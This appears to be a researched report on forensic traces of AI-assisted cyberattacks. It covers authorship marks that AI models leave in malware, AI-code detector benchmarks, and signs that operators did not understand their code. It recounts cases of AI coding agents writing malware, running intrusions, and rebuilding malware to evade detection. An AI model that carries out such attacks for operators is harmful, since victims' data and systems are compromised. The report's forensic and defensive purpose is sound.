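# Forensic traces of AI-assisted cyberattacks by operators who lack understanding

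## What counts as a trace, and what could it show?

In computer security, a forensic trace is anything an attack leaves behind that an investigator can later examine, such as a malicious file, a line in a server's log, or a record of typed commands. AI models now write code for some people who carry out cyberattacks, and in many cases also run the commands. Investigators therefore now have to ask whether traces can show that an operator (the person directing the attack) did not understand what the attack was doing.

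A novice operator is someone who could not build, repair or explain the attack without AI help. Because an AI model can supply the skill they lack, the attack may look more expert than they are. The mismatch may also be visible, for instance when competent code sits next to a mistake that anyone able to write that code would have avoided.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documented cases of this mismatch in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), describing people with few technical skills who had developed ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. The report concluded that the complexity of an attack no longer indicates the attacker's sophistication. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched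 each account's conduct to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The median account used 16 distinct techniques, a breadth that five years earlier might have pointed to a mature and well-funded team. Anthropic's rating of each actor's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of that actor's risk score (r = 0.28, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The study covers only accounts that Anthropic had caught and could describe in detail, so they are not a representative sample of attackers.

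Evidence from criminals' own forums points the other way. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, collected 97,895 discussion threads about AI from November 2022 to December 2025 and read about 3,200 closely. Low-skilled users got little from AI coding tools compared with the ready-made scripts already in circulation, while people who could already program saved time. In a further sample running to July 2026, Claude was widely used for coding, but newcomers still complained that they could not get anything useful out of it. Hughes and colleagues concede that the most effective users may have reasons not to post, though they would have expected more signs of success if novices were benefiting. The two bodies of evidence probably cover different people, because companies see the users who got far enough to be banned, while forums collect complaints from those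 who did not.

An early experiment suggests where the mismatch comes from. For *Hacking with AI* (2024), Hamin and Scott had people with differing amounts of hacking experience solve cyber war games in June 2023, using either ChatGPT or search engines. The model helped novices reach working code and commands faster, but it also gave them output they were poorly equipped to check. Models have improved greatly since then and make fewer errors, but users' ability to spot the remaining ones has not improved with them.

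### How an intrusion proceeds

Hamin and Scott divide an attack into five phases. In reconnaissance, the attacker picks a target and gathers information such as employees' email addresses or the software versions on its servers. The attacker then gains access, commonly by stealing a legitimate user's password or exploiting a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider do something the software's makers did not intend. This first foothold rarely gives access to the valuable data, so in the third phase the attacker tries to gain further privileges and to move from machine to machine, which practitioners call lateral movement. In the fourth phase, impact, the attacker carries out the purpose of the attack by copying files out or encrypting them for ransom. The fifth phase, evasion, is the effort to avoid detection, and in practice it accompanies the others.

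Malware is software made for cyberattacks, such as a program that steals saved passwords or gives the attacker remote control of a computer. Tradecraft means an attacker's working methods, including how well the attacker hides. Operational security is the part of tradecraft that keeps the attacker's identity, tools and plans from being discovered.

A coding agent, such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, is an AI system that writes and runs code to reach a goal stated in ordinary language. As Hughes and colleagues explain, developers train the model to produce not only ordinary text and code but also short structured requests, such as one to read or edit a file. Software around the model detects these requests, carries them out, adds the relevant files to the next prompt and repeats the cycle. An operator can therefore ask for a result and never look at the steps that produced it.

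Of the 832 banned accounts in Guru and colleagues' study, 560 sought AI help with developing malware and only 54 with lateral movement. An investigator in that period would therefore have been more likely to find an AI model's work in a file than in an attacker's actions inside the network, though AI use in live networks grew during the second half of the year.

### Where the evidence arises

The malware file is the most widely shared kind of evidence. Once a security company or researcher has a copy, others can often get one too, and anyone with the skill can analyze it. They may find an authorship mark, which suggests that an AI model wrote the code, or a sign of incomprehension, which suggests that the operator did not understand it. The file normally does not record what the operator asked for or how many attempts it took.

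The victim's records hold more evidence of the attacker's conduct. They include server logs and telemetry, the activity records that security products collect from computers and networks, and can preserve the order of events and the failed attempts. The victim, its security supplier and any outside specialists it hires can see these records, as can the police if the victim calls them. The public usually gets a summary. Logged commands also aren't labelled as written by a person or an AI agent.

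Investigators can normally get evidence from an attacker's own machines only through luck or the attacker's mistakes. This evidence can be very detailed, because coding agents keep session logs that record the user's prompts, the agent's output and the commands it ran. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research arm, collected many such logs from computers where attackers had run agents. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the security company Gambit found a server that a ransomware gang called Aur0ra had accidentally left open to the internet, which let Gambit read 28 chat sessions between the gang and a Cursor agent.

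Finally, the provider, the company that runs the AI model, has records of how accounts use it. Only the provider can compare thousands of users. Outsiders learn only what it decides to publish, and Anthropic states that the cases in its reports are the most notable ones, not typical misuse. An operator who runs an openly available model on a private computer leaves no such records.

### Three separate inferences

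Investigators can use this material to conclude that the attacker used AI, that the operator did not understand the attack, or that a particular person was responsible. Each conclusion needs its own supporting evidence.

A Russian espionage operation shows why evidence of AI use does not establish that the operator lacked understanding. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the group used Claude at every stage, from building target lists to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Its AI agents monitored whether security products had detected its malware, and rebuilt the malware if they had. Anthropic's attribution of the operation agrees with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with the Russian state. Anyone who found AI-written code in this malware and concluded that the operator was a beginner would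 have been wrong. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* gives an example from ordinary crime, describing Gambit's findings as a case of experienced criminals using AI agents to cut out slow manual work.

An operator's lack of understanding also doesn't identify them, because many people share it. According to BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies*, researchers at OALABS recovered the session logs of an amateur who had broken into 14 companies, and got his name from a CV he had asked the agent to edit.

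The second inference is also complicated, because an operator can be skilled in one area and weak in another. Cisco Talos examined five sessions in which an operator had an AI agent build a bulk-email platform. He understood how email providers limit senders and what delivery data was worth, and he caught implausible figures in the agent's reports. But he showed little interest in reading the code and left most repairs to the agent. Talos rated him intermediate to advanced at running mail systems and novice to intermediate as a developer. Signs that he didn't understand his code would have been good evidence about his programming ability but misleading about his other skills.

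Carelessness is also different from a lack of understanding. One criminal in Anthropic's 2026 report, who went by "frkoo", ran ten rented cloud machines that searched 1.8 million Android app files for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. They also exposed the address of one of those machines and several access tokens for Telegram bots. This was poor operational security, but it does not by itself show that frkoo failed to understand the search.

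### How much a trace proves

Forensic scientists have a standard measure for the strength of evidence, the likelihood ratio. It states how many times more often a trace appears if a hypothesis is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(trace, if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(trace, if it is false)

The ratio then updates whatever the investigator believed beforehand:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

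According to the Leverhulme Research Centre for Forensic Science, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes and the United Kingdom's Forensic Science Regulator both endorse the method. Under the European guideline, as summarised by NIST, the American standards agency, the examiner assesses the value of the findings but does not give an opinion on which hypothesis is true.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in five operators behind a certain type of attack is a novice (prior odds of 1 to 4), and that 30 percent of novices leave a particular mistake in their code, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. The likelihood ratio is 3, so finding the mistake raises the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 percent. The operator is still probably not a novice. If only one operator in a hundred were a novice, finding the same mistake would raise the probability to only about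 3 percent. Not finding the mistake would change the probability little in either case, lowering it from 20 percent to about 16 percent in the first.

A second trace multiplies the odds again if it is independent of the first, but often it won't be. If two blunders both come from pasting a model's output unread, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to two, and multiplying their ratios would overstate the case.

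The ratio also depends on the hypothesis. An authorship mark may be many times more common in AI-written code than in human code, which makes it strong evidence that the attacker used AI. But if experts and novices use AI equally often and leave the mark equally often, its ratio for the hypothesis "this operator is a novice" is 1, and it is no evidence about the operator's understanding. The denominator is usually harder to estimate, because a report on one clumsy operator doesn't show how often skilled operators leave the same trace.

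### Unskilled attackers before AI

People were attacking computers with tools they did not understand long before generative AI. In 1994 a teenager released AOHell, a program that let anyone who ran it abuse the online service AOL in several ways. Experienced hackers contemptuously called the users of such tools "script kiddies", or "skids".

The Honeynet Project studied intruders by letting them break into decoy computers. Its *Know Your Enemy* (2000) described how intruders took a tool for one known weakness, scanned the internet for machines that had it and attacked whatever they found. The tools had few options (one offered only A, B or C), so one person's attack could look much like another's. Some of these attackers wrote their own tools and left sophisticated backdoors, while others only knew how to type "go". Both groups searched at random, so even then random targeting was a poor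 sign that an attacker lacked understanding. In a companion paper, the project published fourteen days of intruders' recorded conversations and actions, an early counterpart to today's session logs.

Borrowed tools also meant that the person who wrote an attack program was not the person who used it. According to a paper from GIAC, a body that certifies security professionals, a German hacker called "Mixter" wrote the tool that flooded Yahoo with traffic in February 2000, and a Canadian teenager called "Mafiaboy" apparently used it. Studying the code could at best have led investigators to Mixter. Sellers of attack kits later began to include technical support and then, as Hughes and colleagues recount, to rent out the finished service, so customers needed even less skill.

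Check Point Research's *Huawei Home Routers in Botnet Recruitment* (2017) describes how far an amateur could get by these means. In November 2017 the company's sensors detected attacks around the world that exploited a previously unreported vulnerability in a Huawei home router. The attackers were assembling a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, with a variant of Mirai, malware whose source code had leaked. The volume of traffic and the unknown vulnerability led to speculation that a state was responsible. However, the program contained a lot of unused text, most likely left over from another bot or an earlier version. The email address behind one of the botnet's domains led to a forum member called "Nexus Zeta". On the day the attacks came to light, he had asked for help compiling Mirai (turning its source code into a working program), writing "i heard all you have to do is compile it".

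Check Point concluded that he was a motivated amateur. It could not find out how he had obtained the vulnerability, or whether the personal name on some of his accounts was real. The leftover text was weak evidence, because competent programmers reuse code too. The forum post, which was not part of the malware, was far stronger evidence.

A beginner today can put that request to a coding agent, which will often also compile the program and fix the errors. *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) describes criminals who typed goals such as "fetch credit cards" into Cairn, an open-source tool that uses AI models to work out the steps. Cairn failed against about nine in ten targets, and each success cost roughly $50. The script kiddie of 2000 needed a tool already written for a particular weakness, while Cairn's users did not have to name a weakness. Researchers know what the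 criminals typed because the criminals had left their control panels open to the internet.

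## What marks do AI models leave in malicious code?

When asked for a program, an AI model usually adds explanations, headings and remarks that the computer doesn't need. These are meant for the person who asked, and they stay in the file if that person copies the whole output. The harmless script below, invented for illustration, sorts holiday photographs and has most of the authorship marks that malware analysts look for. Lines that begin with # are comments, which the computer ignores.

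```
# Here is the script you asked for!
# === STEP 1: FIND THE PHOTOS ===
# This line makes a list of every picture in the folder
photos = list_pictures("holiday")

# ✅ STEP 2: SORT THEM BY DATE [citation:3]
# This line puts the oldest picture first
photos.sort(key=date_taken)
```

The user might have saved the script as deepseek_photo_sorter.py, after the model that wrote it. None of these marks changes what it does, so a user can easily leave them in without noticing.

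### Comments, numbered steps and emoji

Experienced programmers mostly comment on what a reader could not work out from the code. The comments in the photo script explain the obvious, as a tutorial would. Models probably write such comments because they learn from tutorials and question-and-answer sites, and because their developers then train them to give answers that users find helpful. These comments stand out in malware because malware authors normally want their code to be hard to read.

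HP's security software caught an early case in June 2024, a French email attachment posing as an invoice. According to HP Wolf Security's *Threat Insights Report* (2024), the attachment held an encrypted archive containing the first of several scripts that together installed AsyncRAT, a freely available program for controlling other people's computers. The attacker had not tried to disguise the scripts, and comments throughout described what each line did, even in simple functions. A press release from HP (2024) added that the functions and variables had names in the attacker's native language. HP thought it highly likely that the attacker had used generative AI.

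HP was judging from style because it had no record of the attacker's prompts. Code copied from an online lesson could contain similar comments, though a lesson is less likely to explain every line of a chain built to deliver one particular piece of malware. In the press release, HP researcher Patrick Schläpfer said that AI lets novices without coding skills write such scripts. That may be true, but the comments do not show that this attacker was a novice.

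By the last quarter of 2025, HP was seeing more scripts like these. According to MSSP Alert's *Attackers Relying More on AI, Inexpensive Components in Campaigns, HP Says*, the company associated their verbose comments and template-like structure with "vibe coding", which means having an AI write software from plain-language requests. HP's researchers also said that attackers were increasingly working like legitimate developers.

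Another early case is FunkSec, a ransomware group that appeared in late 2024 and listed more than 85 victims that December, more than any other group. The clue, described in Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025), was that the comments in the group's public scripts were in perfect English, while its members wrote very basic English elsewhere. The source code of its ransomware showed similar patterns. Check Point could read part of that code because someone in Algeria, probably the author, had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with dozens of antivirus products. Most versions of the finished ransomware also came from Algeria, and one member had posted screenshots that revealed an Algerian location.

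A translation tool could also have produced the perfect English. But FunkSec linked its ransomware to AI in published messages and released a chatbot designed for malicious work. The group's statements alone would be weak evidence, because it wanted publicity and recycled data from older leaks, but they were consistent with the code. Check Point also judged the malware's author to be inexperienced, and the best evidence for that came from what members said rather than from the code comments. One prominent member had asked on a forum what hackers do with leaked data, and another had admitted that the group lacked technical knowledge.

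Symantec's *PureRAT* describes several marks in a single campaign. An attacker in Vietnam sent fake job offers to install PureRAT, which gives remote control of a computer, and similar malware. One script had a detailed Vietnamese comment on almost every step. A second program, which loaded the final malware, had eight numbered "STEP" headings and a note reminding the attacker to paste in the malicious code. Models tend to answer how-to questions with numbered steps, and the numbering can carry over into the code. A model also has to mention any gap it leaves for the user to fill.

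The note alone would be weak evidence, because people write reminders to themselves too. It is more convincing together with the numbering and the comments, but the three are not fully independent, because all of them could come from a model's tendency to write for a reader.

A later version of the Vietnamese script had tick and flame emoji in its comments. Symantec says many AI models put emoji in comments because their training data includes social platforms such as Reddit, but it gives no evidence for this. Later training may also contribute, if the people who rate a model's answers prefer lively ones. Human programmers also use emoji, for example in the messages a program prints on the screen.

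Models sometimes put Markdown headings in code comments. Markdown is a notation that marks headings and lists with ordinary characters such as # and *, and chatbots use it in their answers because chat windows display the formatting. The security company Arctic Wolf found headings of this kind in capital letters more often in malware written with DeepSeek, a Chinese model.

### Model names and citation markers

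Arctic Wolf also found more direct signs of DeepSeek in filenames, many of which began with "deepseek_". In some cases the name also appeared in log files and in the addresses from which the malware updated itself. The company attributes this to attackers copying the model's output, keeping the filename that came with it and using the program right away. One example, deepseek_rootkit, spread between poorly protected servers and used them to mine cryptocurrency. Bugs prevented it from hiding itself deep inside a system, which is what a rootkit is meant to do.

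Anyone can put "deepseek" in a filename, so the name is good evidence of AI use only when other marks support it. Arctic Wolf found markers of the form [citation:N] in comments and in the code itself. DeepSeek inserts these markers when it searches the web before answering, to show which source supports which statement. A person writing a program by hand would have no reason to type one, so the markers must be very strong evidence of AI use, stronger than the filename.

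Even so, the marker shows only that DeepSeek wrote that passage for someone, and the attacker may have copied it from that person. It does suggest that nobody cleaned up the text before using it, which could be due to a lack of understanding or just haste. The marker appears only when the model has searched the web, so most AI-written malware will not contain it, and its absence is very weak evidence that code was written without AI.

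### Arctic Wolf's 22,331 files

Between February 2025 and February 2026, Arctic Wolf searched several malware collections for marks left by AI models. It used YARA rules, which are patterns that identify files containing particular text or byte sequences. The rules matched 22,331 distinct files. Ten of the rules accounted for 90 percent of the matches, and Arctic Wolf published the share from each.

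| What the rule looks for | Share of matches |
|---|---|
| Emoji in batch files (lists of Windows commands) and other scripts | 30% |
| AI-style Python code packed into a stand-alone program | 18% |
| Emoji in executable code of any kind | 9% |
| Requests to an AI model while the malware runs | 8% |
| Access keys for AI services | 7% |
| Leftover AI text, such as disclaimers | 5% |
| Batch files with more comment than code | 5% |
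| AI-style remote-control malware for Microsoft's .NET platform | 4% |
| AI-style malware for Linux and cloud servers | 3% |
| PowerShell scripts in the style of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals | 1% |

The two emoji rules produced well over a third of the matches, so the size of the collection depends heavily on a mark that people also use. Two other rules don't show whether AI wrote the code, because a skilled programmer could write the programs they match without AI help. About 8 percent of the files could send requests to an AI model while running, mostly for simple jobs such as inventing names or composing messages, and about 7 percent contained a key that identifies a paying customer to an AI company.

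Signature-based antivirus products, which compare files with known malware, detected nothing in 39 percent of the files when Arctic Wolf collected them. Only 16 percent had 40 or more detections. The company takes this as a sign that much of the malware was new in structure or built to evade detection. But some of the undetected files may have been harmless or too broken to run, which would also explain why no product flagged them. Arctic Wolf found some that could not work, and its published figures don't include how many of the 39 percent it confirmed as working malware.

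The greater difficulty is that every file is in the collection because it matched a rule, so the collection cannot show how often AI-written malware has these marks, or how much malware AI models write. To measure how often the marks appear, researchers would have to count them in malware known from other evidence to be AI-written, such as files recovered with an attacker's session logs. To calculate the likelihood ratio, they would also need the same count for malware known to be written by humans.

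The same problem affects the study's findings about attackers. Arctic Wolf tied only 1.4 percent of the files to known groups and attributed the overwhelming majority to "unknown or lower-skill actors". But an unidentified author may still be skilled, and a group that tidied up a model's code before using it could have escaped the rules. The company points out that the marks appear whether a state-backed group or a common criminal has used the model. NyxStealer, a password-stealing program that its makers sell to other criminals, was one of the most mature products in the collection. It showed signs of AI-written structure but had also gone through six generations of deliberate improvement.

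Arctic Wolf examined 92 of the files by hand, and more than half had names beginning with "deepseek_". It had chosen these files partly for their distinctive markings, so the proportion in the whole collection may be far lower. Arctic Wolf also links a rise in AI-assisted malware to the release of DeepSeek's R1 model on 20 January 2025. Submissions rose from 155 files in February to 1,441 in March, then stayed between 1,321 and 2,454 a month. The timing fits, but the published series includes no months before the release for comparison, and most of the rules were not specific to DeepSeek.

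### Recognising AI-written code by its style

YARA rules find only patterns that someone has thought to look for. Researchers have also trained classifiers to recognise AI-written code by its overall style, using code stylometry, a method first used on human programmers. They collect programs whose authors are known and measure features of each one, such as the length of its variable names, its indentation and how its instructions are nested. The classifier learns which combinations of features go with which author, and researchers then test it on programs it has not seen.

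In 2015 Caliskan-Islam and colleagues applied the method to entries in Google's Code Jam programming contest and picked the right author out of 1,600 with 92 percent accuracy, according to *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2025). The same paper describes a later test in which researchers edited programs to mislead this system and a similar one, and succeeded in 99 percent of attempts.

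Classifiers for AI-written code also do very well on code that resembles their training data. Paek and Mohan (2025), in *Detection of LLM-Generated Java Code Using Discretized Nested Bigrams*, had OpenAI's models rewrite human-written programs and trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart. It was more than 96 percent accurate for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 976 files, and 99 percent accurate for GPT-4o on 76,089 files.

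Malware analysts have to deal with less familiar code. In 2026, the organisers of SemEval, a series of shared tasks for language researchers, tested this directly by asking teams to build detectors that would work on kinds of code the detectors had not been trained on. *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) reports that the teams received 500,000 labelled training samples, all solutions to algorithm problems in Python, C++ or Java. The test added five more languages, along with research code and production code, which companies run for real users.

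The teams reported their results as F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of the detector's AI verdicts that are correct, with recall, the share of AI-written samples that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues (2026), in *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, built a detector that scored 0.99 on familiar code and 0.35 on the test. It found 88 percent of the AI-written samples, but its precision was only 0.22, so almost four in five of the samples it flagged were human work. Other teams did better. Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken (2026), in *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, reached 0.79 by adapting a language model to give a one-word verdict. Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, trained their system partly on copies of the code with the names and text replaced by generic labels, so that it would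 rely less on vocabulary. Its score, the average of the F1 for human code and the F1 for AI code, was 0.99 on familiar code and 0.85 on the test.

Even that system wrongly flagged 24 percent of the human-written samples, while it caught 94 percent of the AI-written ones, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result is about 3.9. If one malware file in ten were AI-written, a positive result would raise the probability that a file was AI-written from 10 percent to about 30 percent. This assumes that the detector would do as well on malware, which the contest did not test.

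Malware analysts treat heavy commenting as a mark of AI because human-written malware rarely has comments, but in a collection where people write tutorials, heavy commenting points to a person. Chauhan and Nur's detector mistook a fully commented GPT-4 function for human work because the comments resembled a person's tutorial. It also mistook a short human-written function for AI work, partly because the function had no comments.

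*AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) is an even larger test, with about two million samples, 77 models and nine programming languages. The detectors' average score was 0.63 when both the language and the type of code were familiar, 0.42 when only the language was new, and 0.20 when only the type of code was new. Across the whole test, every trained detector did worse than random guessing, which can happen when a detector learns a rule in one setting and applies it in another where it is wrong. These detectors had learned features of contest entries, such as the standard opening lines of a solution, and explanatory words in other kinds of code often led them to mislabel it as AI-written. Every detector mislabeled certain human-written samples, but no AI-written sample was mislabeled by all of them. Asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason about each sample worked better, with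 a score of 0.62 on a small subset, compared with 0.46 for guessing.

Malware is another new type of code for such detectors. An analyst who runs one on malicious files should expect it to flag many human-written files as AI-generated, at least until someone has trained and tested it on malware of known origin.

### Edited and compiled code

Attackers often mix human and AI work by editing a model's output or by having a model rewrite code found elsewhere. *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Skurla, Macko and Simko, 2026) describes a separate part of the SemEval task for such hybrids and for code altered to hide its origin. Orel and colleagues tested both kinds. Their best detector correctly labelled 39 percent of the hybrid samples and labelled another 58 percent as wholly AI-written. It is more useful to an investigator who wants to know only whether AI was involved, because it labelled just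 2 percent of hybrids, and 7 percent of the code that models had written to look human, as purely human. However, the detector again misclassified human work, labelling 23 percent of human-written samples as involving AI.

Results are less clear for AI-written code that another model has rephrased. Bisztray and colleagues report that on a collection called CodeMirage, the F1 score fell from 0.95 to 0.65 after rephrasing. Orel and colleagues, describing the same collection, say the better detectors stayed above 0.80.

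Much malware reaches investigators only as a compiled program. Compiling discards comments, including their Markdown headings and numbered steps, although text that the program displays can survive. This is another reason Arctic Wolf's collection consists largely of scripts and the FunkSec source code on VirusTotal was so useful to Check Point. Bisztray and colleagues note in their review of earlier research that some of a human programmer's style survives compilation. Classifiers can identify authors from compiled programs far more accurately than chance, though less accurately than from source code. The studies of AI-written code described here all used source code, so it is uncertain how well their methods would work on compiled programs.

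### Telling one model's code from another's

Knowing which model wrote a file would help an investigator decide which provider might hold records of the attacker. Bisztray and colleagues tested whether coding style can identify the model. They collected 32,000 working C programs by giving 4,000 programming tasks to eight models, then trained classifiers on four-fifths of the programs. The best classifier distinguished GPT-4.1 from the closely related GPT-4o with 97.6 percent accuracy, and picked the correct model from among five companies' models with 95.4 percent accuracy.

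Comments were the strongest clue. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrote nearly identical programs to print a sentence, but only GPT-4o added comments, which explained two of the lines. Removing all comments lowered one standard classifier's accuracy in the five-model test from 92.7 to 85.5 percent, so the rest of the code still contained a good deal of information.

In *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) tested whether code reveals which model wrote it, using 50,000 programs by 20 models. Their best classifier was 95.8 percent accurate among five OpenAI models and 88.5 percent accurate among all twenty. It still identified the right OpenAI model 90 percent of the time after software shortened the variable names, and about as often after comments and spacing were removed. Obfuscation, which rewrites a program to make it hard to follow,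 lowered the accuracy, but partly undoing it restored accuracy to about 90 percent. The researchers attribute the classifier's continued accuracy to the way data moves through a program, which was much more alike in two programs by the same model than in programs by different models.

Both teams worked on an easier problem than an investigator would face. Every program came from a model on the list, all the models were given the same tasks, and nobody tried to disguise the code. Bisztray and colleagues did not test code from models outside the list.

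The broader tests went much worse. Chauhan and Nur's system had to attribute code to a human or to one of ten model families, and scored 0.35 even after they corrected for the small number of AI-written samples. They suspect that models produce similar code because they are trained on much the same public code and have similar designs, and because contest problems have few good solutions. In Orel and colleagues' test, the best detector recognised 81 percent of the samples from OpenAI's models but only 7 percent of those from DeepSeek's, the family that Arctic Wolf found most prominent in malware. When the code came from a model missing from the training data, the average score for identifying its family fell from 0.15 to 0.05.

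A classifier of this kind always attributes code to one of the models it was trained to recognize, even when the code came from a newer model or one that the attacker runs privately. An investigator who relied on the classifier alone could ask the wrong company for its records.

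## Which signs show that the operator did not understand the code?

To judge whether an operator understood the code, an investigator needs traces that novices leave much more often than competent operators. Authorship marks are poor evidence because established groups have left them in malware that worked.

### Authorship marks in the work of skilled groups

According to Check Point Research's *KONNI Adopts AI to Generate PowerShell Backdoors* (2026), KONNI, a hacking group with links to North Korea, used fake blockchain project documents to target software developers. The documents came with a backdoor, a program that gives an attacker continuing access to a computer. The backdoor was written in PowerShell, a Windows scripting language, and opened with a tidy explanation of its purpose. It also contained the comment "# <– your permanent project UUID" (a UUID is a long identification number).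 The comment is a note to the user, like the reminder in the PureRAT campaign.

Check Point Research thought the tidy layout could not establish AI use by itself and treated the comment as much stronger evidence. Neither suggests that the group lacked understanding of the code. The number was in place and was the same in every sample from the campaign. Before doing anything else, the backdoor checked for analysts' tools and waited for a minimum number of mouse clicks, which helped it avoid running on an automated test machine. The group had also heavily obfuscated the script, so it may not have expected anyone to read the comments.

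Another script in the same attack tried to start a program that wasn't there. Samples from October 2025 included the program, so the reference was left over from an earlier version. An analyst without those samples might have thought a model had invented the program.

MuddyWater is an Iranian espionage group that Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, links to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security. Group-IB, another security company, found emoji in four of the status messages in CHAR, one of the group's backdoors. Both companies took the emoji as a sign of AI use, but the group was clearly competent. Another of its programs shut itself down on computers in a particular network that turned out to be a decoy for catching attackers.

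MuddyWater also left work unfinished. Group-IB obtained the code of a MuddyWater control server, which defined five commands but implemented only one. Unit 42 watched the group operate on a test computer and send an instruction that the malware there had no code to handle. The operator either made a mistake or was used to a different version.

IBM X-Force's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* describes a third case, an intrusion in early 2026 by Hive0163, an organised crime group responsible for several major ransomware attacks. The group installed Slopoly, a PowerShell backdoor that AI had probably written, on one server. The script's comments describe it as "polymorphic", meaning that it rewrites its own code as it runs, but it cannot do this. The script also defines a jitter function, which would normally vary the time between the backdoor's messages, but never calls it.

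IBM X-Force considered Slopoly "mediocre at best", although it kept the group's access to the server for more than a week. Hive0163 had several other backdoors in the network and installed Slopoly late, which suggests that it was testing the script under real conditions. An experienced group can reasonably use mediocre code when little depends on it. The false label may also be a smaller mistake than it seems, because the tool that generated Slopoly could probably give each copy different names and settings.

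*VoidLink* (Check Point Research, 2026) describes an even more capable developer, probably working alone, who directed AI to write almost all of an advanced malware framework. These cases show that skilled operators also leave authorship marks, but they can't show how often.

### Code that could never have run

Some of the files in Arctic Wolf's collection could not work at all, and one of the most common signs of this was the line "import mimikatz". In Python, "import" loads a library, a package of ready-made code, but Mimikatz is a Windows program for stealing passwords. Python finds no library of that name and stops with an error before it runs any of the malicious lines.

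Models produce such lines because they generate code that resembles what they have seen, and a line that imports a famous tool by name resembles thousands of legitimate import lines. An operator who knew what Mimikatz was would probably notice the mistake when reading the script, and even one who didn't could discover that something was wrong by running it once. Finding a file like this in an actual attack therefore suggests that the operator could not read the code and either had not tested it or had not understood the error message.

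It is hard to tell whether the file was ever part of an attack. Arctic Wolf interprets these samples as the work of people who were learning, pasting in one output after another until something ran. That is consistent with a lack of understanding, but a competent programmer in a hurry might also save a model's first attempt, see the error and fix it. If a security product or a public scanning site picked up that first attempt, it would look exactly like a novice's. Researchers also write malware to demonstrate techniques, and their files can end up in the same collections.

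An analyst with only one file also can't rule out that the author wrote a second file called mimikatz, which Python would have loaded from the same folder. This seems unlikely for most of the samples.

Records from victims help with most of these doubts. Unit 42 has such records for twelve malware samples with some connection to AI, found on computers its products protect in three countries. Seven were variants of FunkSec's ransomware. A broken script from a victim's computer would be much better evidence than the same script from a public collection, because somebody had at least tried to use it.

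### Placeholders that nobody filled in

A model can't know the address of the attacker's own server, so it leaves a placeholder for the operator to replace.

In *APT36*, Schipor, Vrabie and colleagues describe malware that they link with medium confidence to a Pakistan-based espionage group that mainly targets the Indian government. One program stole passwords saved in web browsers and was supposed to send them to the group's server. The attacker had not replaced the template text with the server's address, so the program could never have delivered the passwords.

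This is stronger evidence than KONNI's comment, which was beside a value that had been included, because this group left out a value the program needed to work. Anyone who had followed the program from beginning to end would have seen that it had nowhere to send the passwords.

But the group was also working very fast. It produced new variants daily, infected most victims with several programs at once and kept older, proven tools as a fallback. An expert working this way could also overlook a placeholder, because losing one program mattered little. A test build is a less likely explanation, since Schipor and colleagues report that the group had deployed the password stealer. They identify another of its programs, ZigLoader, as a probable proof of concept because it only opened the Windows calculator.

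A second error in the group's malware is easier to miss. One backdoor had a command meant to check whether an infected computer was still in contact, based on how long ago it was last seen. But the command first reset that time to the present, so it always returned "online". An operator who tried it on a working computer would have got the right answer and had no reason to suspect a fault. Only someone who read the code, or tested the command on a computer that had gone offline, would have found the mistake.

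The group used AI to write malware in Crystal, Zig and Nim, little-known programming languages that many security products are less well tuned to. Its members may be experienced spies who are new to those languages, much as the bulk-email operator studied by Cisco Talos was skilled at his trade but did not understand his code. The empty placeholder therefore shows that nobody checked this program properly, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the group can run an operation.

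### Features that exist only in name

The deepseek_rootkit worm from Arctic Wolf's collection could spread and mine cryptocurrency, but the hiding function that gave it its name did not work. The author could have found this by checking whether the worm still appeared in the list of running programs.

The failed rootkit is only modest evidence that the worm's author did not understand the code. An author who released it without checking that it worked may not have known what a rootkit was for, but rootkits are hard to write, and competent programmers make mistakes in them too. The author may also have known about the fault and not cared, since the worm could mine without the rootkit. The evidence would be stronger if the author had told someone that the rootkit worked.

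A subtler case is TuxBot, a system for controlling a botnet. According to Security Affairs' *TuxBot v3*, the developer asked an AI model for Argon2id, a method of protecting stored passwords. The model could not load the right library, so it used a simpler method but kept the comments about Argon2id and labeled each result Argon2id. Logins could still work normally, and the output would have looked like Argon2id to the developer.

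A lack of testing does not explain the fault in how TuxBot stored passwords. Unit 42, which investigated the botnet, found 254 reports from performance tests in January 2026, covering 12 methods of attack. Those tests measured how much traffic the botnet could send, so they would not have revealed the fault. Someone who knew what Argon2id involves would have found it by reading the code. The false label is therefore good evidence that the developer either had not read that part of the code or had not understood it, but it does not show which.

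### How Sicarii's ransomware defeated its own purpose

The most striking errors are those that stop an attacker from getting paid. To see why they matter, it helps to know how ransomware is supposed to work. IBM X-Force's account of Interlock, the ransomware that Hive0163 uses, shows a common arrangement:

1. The criminals hold a pair of matching keys. Anyone with the public key can lock data, but only the private key can unlock it. They put the public key in the malware and keep the private one.
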